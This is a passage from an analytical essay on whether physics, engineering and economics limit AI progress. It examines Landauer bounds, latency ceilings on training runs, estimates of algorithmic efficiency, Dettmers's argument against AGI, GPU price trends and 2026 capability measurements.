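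If energy efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, chips would need about 58 years to close the gap. If the estimate that ordinary CMOS processors can improve 200-fold is right, they could cover only about a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and the rest would require another kind of device.

### Are there ten erasures per operation?

The figure of 10 comes from comparing the information that goes into an operation with the information that comes out, and a real circuit may erase far more. To multiply two 8-bit numbers, an ordinary multiplier first multiplies every binary digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes 64 AND gates. If the digits are random, each gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so its output carries 0.81 bits of information. A circuit that clears these outputs one at a time must use at least enough energy to erase about 52 bits before it adds anything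 up.

With 52 erasures per operation, the gap shrinks from 6.5 to 5.8 orders of magnitude. It shrinks to less than 5 if the circuit also discards the energy of each signal, because a reliable switch needs a barrier about 16 times the Landauer minimum.

A better-designed machine could erase far less information. Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which uses each number many times and adds each product to a running total. While both factors are still in memory, the machine could undo an addition by subtracting their product, so the step loses no information except through rounding. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes 2 billion operations but involves only 2 million input numbers and 1 million results. If each number takes 8 bits, erasing all 3 million at the end works out to 0.012 bits erased per operation.

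That would widen the gap to more than 9 orders of magnitude, but the multiplier would have to be a reversible circuit that undoes its own intermediate results. Davidson excludes such circuits and notes that they could exceed his limit. His 10 is a reasonable middle value, though it describes neither an ordinary multiplier nor the best physically possible machine.

The Landauer bound can also apply to what a model learns. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, a learner that reuses its memory must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit it acquires about its surroundings. The result does not cover a learner that copies information reversibly into blank memory, unless we count the energy needed to prepare that memory.

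A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can store at most 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so by this calculation, the minimum energy needed to learn them is about 5 × 10^-8 joules. Davidson's minimum for a run of 10^26 FLOP is some 70 trillion times larger because present training methods use an enormous number of operations for each bit that a model retains. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for each operation, but no known law of physics determines how many operations learning requires.

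### Why chips have to wait

A developer with enough energy still has to finish the run in a reasonable time. Using more chips helps only if they can work simultaneously, and two features of training force them to wait:

- A model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. After a pass forwards through the layers, the program works backwards through them to find out how to change each parameter.
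- The program processes text in batches and changes the parameters after each one. The next batch needs the updated parameters.

Within a batch, chips can divide up the text or the large matrices inside a layer. They can also take different layers, like workers on an assembly line. In "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, each chip can hold a different group of parameters. All these methods require chips to exchange data.

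Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how far developers can spread a training run over more chips. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the obvious method takes n³ multiplications but involves only 3n² numbers, so larger matrices give a chip more arithmetic to do for each number it moves. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications of 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory, so it needs matrices with roughly 900 rows and columns to stay busy. Spreading the same work over more chips gives each chip a smaller piece, and eventually the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

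Larger batches would provide more work to share, but they have diminishing returns. Each batch gives an estimate of the direction in which the parameters should move, and more text makes the estimate less noisy. In an approximation that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, the improvement from one step is

largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size).

When the batch size equals the noise scale, a step achieves half the largest possible improvement. Doubling the batch raises this to two-thirds, so twice the computation produces only a third more progress per step.

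The noise scale rises as the model improves, because smaller errors take more text to detect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the useful batch size grows with the sixth root of the run's compute, so a run with a million times the compute can use batches only ten times as large.

They then simulated three-month runs on different chips to find the training run size at which utilisation falls below 80 per cent of what a single chip achieves. For H100s and non-sparse models, this happens at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The older A100 does slightly better, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because the H100's arithmetic is about three times as fast but its connections to other servers are only twice as fast. Beyond these thresholds, adding chips still speeds up training, but by less and less.

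### A ceiling near 2 × 10^31 FLOP

Slow data transfer wastes chips, and a developer can compensate by buying more of them. Latency, the delay before even the smallest task or message is complete, can't be reduced that way. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive a ceiling from it as follows:

1. A GPU takes at least 4.5 microseconds to perform a matrix multiplication, however small. Sending a message to another chip takes about as long, which makes 9 microseconds.
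2. A model with 100 blocks, each containing two matrix multiplications, needs 400 of them in sequence to process a batch forwards and backwards. That takes 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months therefore leave time for about 2.2 billion batches. At 4 million tokens each, the run gets through 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
4. The Chinchilla law recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, so the model has about 430 trillion parameters.
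5. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Multiplying the three numbers gives 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

The ceiling is proportional to

(batch size × length of run ÷ number of layers ÷ delay)².

Because of the square, modest changes in the assumptions move it a long way.

| Change | Effect on the ceiling |
|---|---|
| A run of six months instead of three | 4 times as high |
| Half as many layers | 4 times as high |
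| Batches ten times as large | 100 times as high |
| A delay of 0.9 microseconds instead of 9 | 100 times as high |

The threshold where utilisation falls can also be raised. In the simulations, cutting every delay tenfold raised it to 10^29 FLOP, and making the connections between all chips as fast as those within one server raised it to 4 × 10^29. Doing both raised it to 5 × 10^31.

The assumption about batch size matters even more. DeepSeek researchers found that the best batch size grew with roughly the cube root of compute instead of the sixth root. If that holds for much larger models, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^33 FLOP and the ceiling to as much as 3 × 10^36 FLOP. A run at that ceiling would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this extrapolation rather optimistic, but complain that such an important question has received very little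 research.

Light travels 2.7 kilometres in 9 microseconds, so within a single building, most of the 9-microsecond delay comes from the equipment. If the delay were 0.9 microseconds, light would travel only 270 metres in that time, and the layout of the building would begin to matter.

Distance matters much more if a developer splits a run between cities. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. If two sites that far apart share each batch and exchange data twice per batch, the exchanges add 10 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 3.6 milliseconds. Under the formula, this lowers the ceiling about 14-fold, to 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. Better equipment could hardly shorten the delay, but a training method that let the sites exchange data less often would avoid most of it.

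The figure of 2 × 10^31 is therefore an engineering limit with a physical component. It applies to models with many layers that learn from one batch after another, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge that an unexpected change in algorithms could invalidate it. It also covers only a single pass through a fixed text. In reinforcement learning, a program can score an attempt only after the attempt finishes, and their calculation leaves out that delay.

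A developer would probably run out of data or money first. The 8.6 × 10^15 tokens in step 3 are nearly 30 times the estimated stock of public human text. At September 2024 rental prices, even a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that if the compute of the largest runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year, runs would reach 10^28 FLOP in about three years and the latency ceiling in about seven. Anthropic's chief science officer has since disclosed, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, reports Anthropic's clarification that this includes reinforcement learning. The largest Claude models may have used more. But a developer starting from 10^26 FLOP would still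 need more than three years of growth at the same rate to reach 10^28, so that threshold is probably further off than the 2024 estimate implied.

### Power supply and waste heat

Forethought also estimates how much more energy AI could use. AI uses 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, by its estimate, and that share could perhaps grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase humanity's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would let AI use 300,000 times as much energy, a little over 5 orders of magnitude more. Capturing all the Sun's output in space would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

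The factor of 3,000 is physically possible but extreme. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times that is 60,000 terawatts, roughly a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Land, money and politics would almost certainly limit energy use well before that point.

Almost all the energy that a computer uses ends up as heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, a speculative essay, point out that solar and wind power redirect heat that the Sun already supplies, while nuclear and fossil power add new heat. (Solar panels are not entirely neutral, because a dark panel absorbs light that pale ground would have reflected.)

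A rough calculation shows that waste heat alone would not restrict AI for a long time. The Earth radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so 1 per cent more heat would raise its radiating temperature by about a quarter of 1 per cent, or 0.6 °C. That extra heat is about 60 times humanity's present energy use. The carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels could restrict AI much sooner.

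### How fast algorithms improve

All these limits concern physical operations. Forecasting what a model will be able to do also requires estimating how much performance developers will get from each operation, and published estimates differ widely.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single scale of capability. It separates the effect of algorithms from that of compute in three steps:

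1. Compare models that a developer trained by the same recipe with different amounts of compute. This shows how many points extra compute adds.
2. Subtract the contribution of compute from the scores of the leading models in each year. Better algorithms get the credit for what remains, which grows by about 0.3 points a year.
3. Work out how much extra compute would have produced the same gain.

The central estimate is that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, but this depends heavily on step 1. If ten times the compute adds 0.4 points, a gain of 0.3 points is equivalent to using 10^(0.3/0.4), or 5.6, times the compute. If it adds only 0.2 points, the same gain is equivalent to using 32 times the compute. Depending on the family of models used in step 1, the estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year.

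Another difficulty is that many improvements help more in large runs than in small ones. An earlier study estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold over about ten years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested improvements on very small models, at around 10^15 FLOP, and found a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. At the scale of 2023 models, it estimates a gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 72 per cent of that gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with transformers, which use attention. Most of the rest came from using the Chinchilla law to better balance model size and the amount of training text.

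Progress in algorithms therefore depends partly on progress in hardware. A researcher who had kept training at 10^15 FLOP would have gained very little from a decade of new methods. If runs stopped growing because chips stopped improving, part of the measured progress in algorithms would probably stop too. The usual calculation of effective compute leaves out this connection because it multiplies separate growth rates for hardware and algorithms.

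Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that scale dependence weakens the case for an explosion in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software while the amount of hardware stays the same. But he expects the effect to be small. He thinks AI companies probably compare new methods with old ones every few months, and compute grows too little in that time to inflate their measurements much. His argument rests on a guess about what companies do internally, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

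Some studies also count better data as algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two factors multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is far below the sixfold estimate, but they used small runs and public methods, and their results leave out reinforcement learning.

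Kaplan, who has access to Anthropic's private figures, concludes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are consistent because researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms.

Kaplan also published the loss that Anthropic's models reached after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. OpenAI had released similar figures for 13 of its models a few weeks earlier. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

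This is strong evidence against a plateau in pretraining, but it does not show how much of the acceleration came from larger runs, better algorithms or different data. OpenAI measured the loss on its own program code, so training on more code could account for some of the acceleration. As Kaplan notes, the measure also does not capture what a model learns later through reinforcement learning.

### Twelve orders of magnitude in software

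Davidson, in a note for Forethought, estimates that software could eventually increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. That would take about 15 years at a sixfold gain each year, or about 25 years at a threefold gain. The estimate has two parts, based on very different evidence.

The first 5 orders of magnitude come from a comparison with the human brain. Davidson estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, or 10^15 FLOP per second for about 30 years. He expected GPT-6 to need 10^29 FLOP, assuming that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations was as useful as one of the brain's, the brain would learn 100,000 times as efficiently as GPT-6.

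Human-level learning is physically possible with far less energy than a large training run uses, because the human brain does it. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so 30 years of learning take about 2 × 10^10 joules. A 10^26-FLOP training run at 10^13 FLOP per joule takes 10^13 joules, about 500 times as much.

However, the brain's existence does not establish the figure of 5. The brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, and estimates of its equivalent speed vary by several orders of magnitude. Evolution may also have done part of the training in advance, as critics of the comparison with human data efficiency have argued. The other end of the comparison is uncertain too, because Kaplan's disclosure indicates that some leading models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. If one of them were as capable as a person in every respect, the gap would be 2 orders of magnitude instead of 5,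 and the total would fall from 12 to 9. Current models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so nobody can make this comparison precisely.

The other 7 orders of magnitude are the midpoint of an estimate that software could surpass the brain by 4 to 10. Davidson and a co-author got this range by listing ways to improve on human learning. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and the brain has had little training for its size. Its algorithms must work within biological constraints, and people can share what they know only through language.

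They asked various people to guess the gain from each improvement. One guess was that better data could make learning "at least 3x and plausibly 300x" as efficient. Multiplied together, the low guesses gave 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones gave 12, which they reduced to 10 because some of the gains might overlap.

In the discussion under *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a critic asked why the upper figure was 300 rather than three million. The critic wrote that the known physical limits, such as the Landauer bound, barely constrain these guesses, and that readers might mistake a detailed model for evidence. Davidson conceded that one component, a 3- to 30-fold gain from fundamentally better learning algorithms, was "especially ungrounded" and should have a much wider range. But he maintained that the list was still informative, because people might have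 been unable to think of any large improvement on the brain, and instead several seemed possible.

I think Davidson is right that the list gives good reasons to expect that software can surpass the brain, since it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had found the most efficient way to learn. But I think the critic is right about the numbers, because the list gives hardly any reason to prefer 7 orders of magnitude to 3 or 15. Although the note's title refers to "effective physical limits", this part of the argument doesn't use any law of nature.

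Adding the separate estimates for software, chips and energy gives 23 orders of magnitude more effective compute on Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's output. Forecasting capability from such a total also requires knowing how ability grows with effective compute. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities. If each further step in ability takes ten times the effective compute, 23 orders of magnitude allow 23 steps. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, they allow it to grow by a factor of 10^23. Genewein and colleagues think the truth could be at either extreme or anywhere in between.

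### A ceiling of unknown height

Any given computer has a provable limit on how well its software can perform. A machine with M bits of memory can start in at most 2^M different states, so it can run at most 2^M different programs. On any test with a fixed time limit and a numerical score, one of these programs must do at least as well as all the others, so no improvement in software can take the machine past that program's score.

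This bound is proved, but we can't use it to work out how high the best score is. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, or 6.4 × 10^11 bits, and the number of programs that fit into it has about 190 billion digits. Nobody could find the best program by trying them all, since even the 2^256 keys of a cipher are far too many to try. The limit also rises with every chip added.

Mathematicians have a more informative description of the best possible learner, which they call AIXI. It considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent can achieve a higher average reward over all computable tasks, if simpler tasks count for more. But no computer can run AIXI, and brute-force approximations need rapidly growing compute for each small gain. The theory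 therefore defines the best possible performance but doesn't show how close a real machine could get to it.

Genewein and colleagues also list limits that would apply even to an AI far more capable than any group of people. The table gives an example for each of their categories.

| Type of limit | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal travels faster than light | How many operations a task requires |
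| Real time | A five-year drug trial takes five years | Whether a simulation could replace the trial |
| Moving matter | A factory takes energy, materials and time to build | How much faster than today somebody could build it |
| Knowledge and measurement | Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly | How far ahead a useful weather forecast can reach |
| Complexity theory | If P ≠ NP, some problems have no method that is fast in every case | Whether the cases that matter are hard |
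| Logic | No program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop | Whether it can decide this for the programs people write |

They comment that these limits "do not easily allow for making predictions" about particular abilities, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. For ageing, the Landauer bound and the speed of light are almost irrelevant. A forecaster would need to know which kinds of damage a body can repair, how many experiments finding the treatments would take, and how long each experiment has to last.

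## Arguing from chips to AI: the pessimistic and the optimistic versions

Physics and mathematics don't settle how capable AI will become or how soon, so many forecasters argue by analogy from the history of chips. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of a book on analogical arguments, Easwaran notes that these arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people typically use them in fields they don't yet understand well. But some analogies are far better than others, and philosophers have tried to work out why.

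### What an analogy needs

An argument by analogy has a source, which people already understand, and a target, which they want to understand. The two share some features, the source has a further feature, and the arguer concludes that the target has it too.

Counting shared features is not enough to justify an argument by analogy. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives an example in which "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that lines of the same length do.

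In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for analogies in science:

1. The source and the target share features that people can observe.
2. In the source, a causal relation ties the shared features to the further feature, and nothing rules out the same relation in the target.
3. As far as anyone knows, the target does not lack anything essential to that relation.

Physicists once modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. Hesse held that this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

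Bartha thinks these requirements are on the right track but too strict. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. From these he predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attract electricity. His argument was a good one even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, only that they occurred together.

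Bartha's own version has two conditions. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the conclusion in the source, by a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference between source and target. Even an analogy that meets both conditions may show only that an idea is worth investigating, while forecasters usually want a probability or a date.

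### Chips and machine learning side by side

| Feature | Chips | Machine learning | Does it imply a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small gains add up to a smooth trend | Better lenses, resists and transistor shapes | Better data, designs and training methods | No |
| Progress gets more expensive | A leading factory costs up to about $20 billion | Investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year | Only if the money stops growing |
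| Inputs are finite | Silicon area, power | Chips, power, human text | Only if nothing can replace the input |
| There is a smallest unit | The atom | None known | Yes, for chips |
| A fixed quantity shrinks towards that unit | The distance between transistors | None known | Yes, for chips |

The limit in chips follows from the last two rows alone. Chip research would have become more expensive even if engineers could divide matter forever.

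The closest counterpart in machine learning to the physical limit in chips is the floor on loss, but nobody can locate that floor precisely, and a model that reached it might be extremely capable. The pessimistic analogy fails Bartha's second condition because the features that produce the limit in chips have no known equivalent in machine learning.

The features that machine learning shares with chipmaking do support a weaker conclusion. Both depend on several kinds of improvement, so one measure of AI progress could stall while others continue, just as clock speeds stalled while other measures of chip progress kept improving. This is a reason for caution when extrapolating a single curve, but we can't infer from it when the curve will flatten or at what level.

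The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule makes analogies work. In his view, each good analogy depends on a particular fact that covers both cases. Galileo could infer that the Moon has mountains from points of light ahead of the advancing sunlight, because mountains catch the light there as they do on Earth. Chips and AI models share at least one such fact, since an AI model is a calculation that runs on chips.

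### Dettmers's case against further progress

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers builds his argument on that fact. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can. Dettmers, who researches how to run models with low-precision numbers, complains that people discuss AI as an abstract idea and forget that computation is physical. He mostly treats chips as an input to AI, so the objections to the analogy do not apply to his argument. It depends on five premises.

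| Premise | Kind of limit |
|---|---|
| Moving data costs more as the distance grows | A physical bound on the speed of signals, plus engineering limits on wires and memory |
| GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" | Trend-based, with an engineering explanation |
| Transformers are "close to physically optimal" | None of the five, because nobody has stated the bound |
| Linear progress needs exponential resources | Trend-based |
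| One or two years of scaling remain | Engineering, and mainly economic |

**Moving data.** A processor keeps the data it is about to use in small memories called caches. Dettmers points out that the three levels of cache on a chip use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their contents are further from the circuits that calculate. As transistors shrink, the efficiency of arithmetic improves faster than that of memory. He writes that memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip, and that engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations per second but could not supply it with data.

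He also states that the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay in a plain wire, because its resistance and capacitance both increase with length. But chipmakers put amplifiers along long wires, so the delay grows only in proportion to the distance. The physical limit is therefore weaker than he claims. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that data movement starts to leave chips underused at about 200 times the compute of a 10^26-FLOP run, and that the latency ceiling is about 1,000 times higher than that.

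Dettmers accepts that GPUs have improved since 2018, but he attributes the gains to features that engineers can add only once. His list includes 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores (circuits specialised for multiplying matrices), faster memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He expects the gains from arranging chips better within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

He is right that shorter numbers are a temporary source of speed. Designers have gone from 32 bits to 4 by halving the length three times, and only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit. Number length is the only quantity in AI hardware that shrinks towards a smallest unit. Whether something else can replace it as a source of speed is an open engineering question.

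Dettmers argues that to process information, a model has to combine nearby pieces and bring in distant ones. He thinks the transformer does both in about the simplest way, so he expects little from further research on its design. But he doesn't supply what a claim of optimality needs, as in the theorem about sorting: a definition of the task, a list of allowed operations and a measure of the resources used. Even if he is right about the design, developers can still improve the training data and method, and such improvements account for much of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency.

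Dettmers supports the premise about exponential resources with the example of particle physics, where experiments cost billions of dollars and recent ones have mainly ruled theories out. He adds that most new ideas in a mature field are refinements of old ones, so their benefits overlap.

Suppose that he is right and each equal step in AI takes ten times the physical compute of the one before. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use, 1.5-fold a year for hardware and 2.5-fold for investment, compute grows 3.75-fold a year and a step takes

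ln 10 ÷ ln 3.75 ≈ 1.7 years.

If hardware stopped improving, compute would grow 2.5-fold a year and a step would take 2.5 years. Progress would slow by about a third but continue as long as investment kept growing. Moore's law also depended on growing investment during the decades it continued, because each generation of factories cost more than the last.

Dettmers reasons that better GPUs used to cancel the exponential cost of scaling, and that developers must now pay all of it. He concludes that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left", because further improvements will be "physically infeasible". But in this argument developers run out of money, and how much investors will provide depends on what they expect to earn, not on a law of nature.

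### An analogy with the brain

Dettmers does use one analogy, between computers and brains. He writes that the energy in an animal's diet limits the size of its brain. He says human brains could not be larger because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and her gut cannot absorb enough nutrients for larger ones. He then states that digital computation is close to "the same limits".

If the source is right about the biology, brain size is limited by the energy that one body can take in. The owner of a data centre can connect it to another power station, or build a second data centre and link the two, so the biological limit does not carry over. Computers do face limits on power and cooling, but a forecaster has to work them out from electricity supplies and chip designs.

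The claim in Dettmers's title also depends on his definition of AGI, which includes only systems that can do physical work. He expects little from robots because data about the physical world is expensive to collect. Someone could accept everything he writes about robots and still expect AI to take over most work that people do at a computer.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads GPU software work at Together AI, answered Dettmers within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument. Fu says developers often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak speed when they train leading models, and often less than 10 per cent when they run them. He also calls models a lagging indicator, because those available in December 2025 were trained on older chips and clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had yet to produce any.

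Together AI has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells computing services and employs Fu to make them more efficient. But the 20 per cent figure is plausible, and Dettmers doesn't dispute that better software would help. He and Fu disagree about why utilisation is so low.

If low utilisation is mostly due to poor software, programmers can fix it. If it is due to chips waiting for data, as Dettmers's premise about moving data implies, much of the gap will remain. Both causes probably contribute. In either case, the gain is another one-off, because utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent. Raising it from 20 to 60 per cent would triple the useful computation, which equals less than three years of hardware progress at 1.5-fold a year.

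Fu's point about older chips is stronger as a criticism of Dettmers's timing. Dettmers had taken Google's Gemini model as a possible sign of a plateau. But a model's performance reflects hardware decisions its developer made a year or more earlier, so it is weak evidence of what the chips then arriving would make possible.

### Earlier deadlines

Dettmers has made similar forecasts for a decade. Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, estimated the computing power of the brain and concluded that a technological singularity, or runaway growth in AI, was unlikely this century. In a November 2017 comment, he added that AGI would take at least a hundred years, which he described as a lower bound rather than a prediction.

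The 2015 estimate was at least 10^21 operations per second, a million times the figure that Davidson uses. It multiplied the number of neurons by their firing rate, the number of synapses per neuron, the number of branches per neuron that receive signals, and several steps of recent history. This counts operations for every combination of a synapse and a branch, although any given branch has only a minority of the neuron's synapses.

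More importantly, a calculation of this kind shows how much computing would be enough to imitate a brain in detail, which puts an upper limit on what human-level AI requires. Anyone claiming that computers cannot reach that level needs a lower limit, and so a reason why no other method could do the same job with less computing.

He posted a later comment on a forum as tim_dettmers in about 2020, judging by his mention of writing on the subject five years earlier. He listed the size of atoms, the heat that a surface can give off, errors in printing small structures, the speed of light and the slowness of large memories. "All these physical boundaries will be hit within a couple of years", he wrote, and he expected models not to improve much further. He thought two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic, with perhaps one or two more from sparse models, and saw quantum computers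 as the only real route to AGI.

How badly this forecast failed depends on what the orders of magnitude measure. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26. For those models, training compute grew by less than 2.5 orders of magnitude, which is within his range. But the models improved enormously, so he was roughly right about the compute but wrong about what developers could do with it.

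The predicted date for reaching the limits has also moved, from a couple of years after about 2020 to one or two years after December 2025. This shift justifies some suspicion of the forecast, though the newer argument could still be correct.

### GPU prices since 2018

Epoch AI measures a chip's performance as its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Working twice as fast on numbers half as long leaves this measure unchanged, so it excludes most of the gain from shorter numbers. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as its P100 from 2016. It costs about 5.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective.

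Part of that increase came from tensor cores, which the P100 lacked and which Dettmers counts as a one-off gain. The A100 of 2020 already had them. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 delivers about 3.6 times as much per dollar as the A100, or a doubling every 2.7 years.

Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gives a further check, because neither tensor cores nor shorter numbers affect it. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) lists 32-bit performance per dollar for individual cards. In *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago*, Ponce charts these data and finds that the best performance per dollar on the market rose about 100-fold from 2008 to 2022, growing fastest after 2017.

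Judging by their specifications, therefore, GPUs did not reach their best performance per cost in 2018. Dettmers could fairly answer that peak arithmetic is the wrong measure, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. Specifications can overstate practical gains. Nvidia's RTX 3080 has almost three times the 32-bit speed of the RTX 2080, released two years earlier, but it runs games only about 1.65 times as fast.

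His prediction about future chips is harder to test because Epoch AI's series ends in December 2025, the month of his post. From the start of 2023 to then, performance per dollar across all AI chips sold grew by about 49 per cent a year on average. It grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A curve fitted in mid-2024 would have shown a convincing plateau.

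Prices also include profits. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 in these figures, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit margin. If competition forced that margin down, performance per dollar would rise without any change to the chips.

### Capability in 2026

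If Dettmers was right about Gemini, a plateau in AI should have begun to appear by now. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a program can check.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has not levelled off either. Its best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of that trend.

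METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no strong diminishing returns. It cautions that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

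These results are strong evidence against a plateau in 2025 or 2026. They also make it unlikely that only trivial software improvements remained, because Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

They are much weaker evidence about scaling itself. If the gains came mainly from algorithms, 2026 did not test what much larger training runs would achieve. Dettmers's two years also do not end until December 2027, and he had warned that research might overtake scaling and turn expensive data centres into a liability. His premise about exponential resources has not been refuted either, because a company whose AI systems do part of its research has more research labour than before, so faster progress may reflect faster growth in resources.

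The gains are also uneven. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's tests with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. According to Newsroom America, the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work such as choosing a research direction.

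A forecaster who distrusts the benchmarks can therefore expect slower practical progress than METR's curve suggests. But this gap comes from the difference between tests and ordinary work, not from physical limits on transistor size or data movement.

### The record of false alarms

Optimists reply that people have heard all such warnings before. According to an old quip, the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. The chip industry's 1999 roadmap called for 100-nanometre features by 2005 and listed some of the obstacles as having "no known solutions". Paul Packan, a respected researcher at Intel, warned in *Science* that Moore's law was in serious danger. Engineers found the solutions, and by 2021 transistor density had risen roughly 300-fold.

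This argument meets Bartha's conditions better than the pessimistic analogy does. The chip forecasts that failed had usually treated some feature of the equipment then in use as permanent, as Henderson found in lithography. Companies had strong reasons to change that equipment and enough money to try several alternatives at once. AI developers are in a similar position, with investment growing quickly and many teams working on each obstacle. The failed chip forecasts are a good reason to distrust a limit on AI that depends on present chips, training methods or supplies of text.

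The failure of earlier predicted limits gives no reason to distrust a physical or proved bound, because nobody has ever passed such a bound while meeting its conditions.

The record of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, even for engineering limits. If a trend will end in 2040, every earlier prediction that it was about to end will be false, and in 2039 the record will contain only false alarms. A forecaster would see the same record if the trend had another century to run. The failed predictions are therefore little evidence of how close the end is now.

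Laplace's rule of succession puts a number on the induction. If all of n warnings have failed, and the next one is of the same kind, the rule gives a chance of

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

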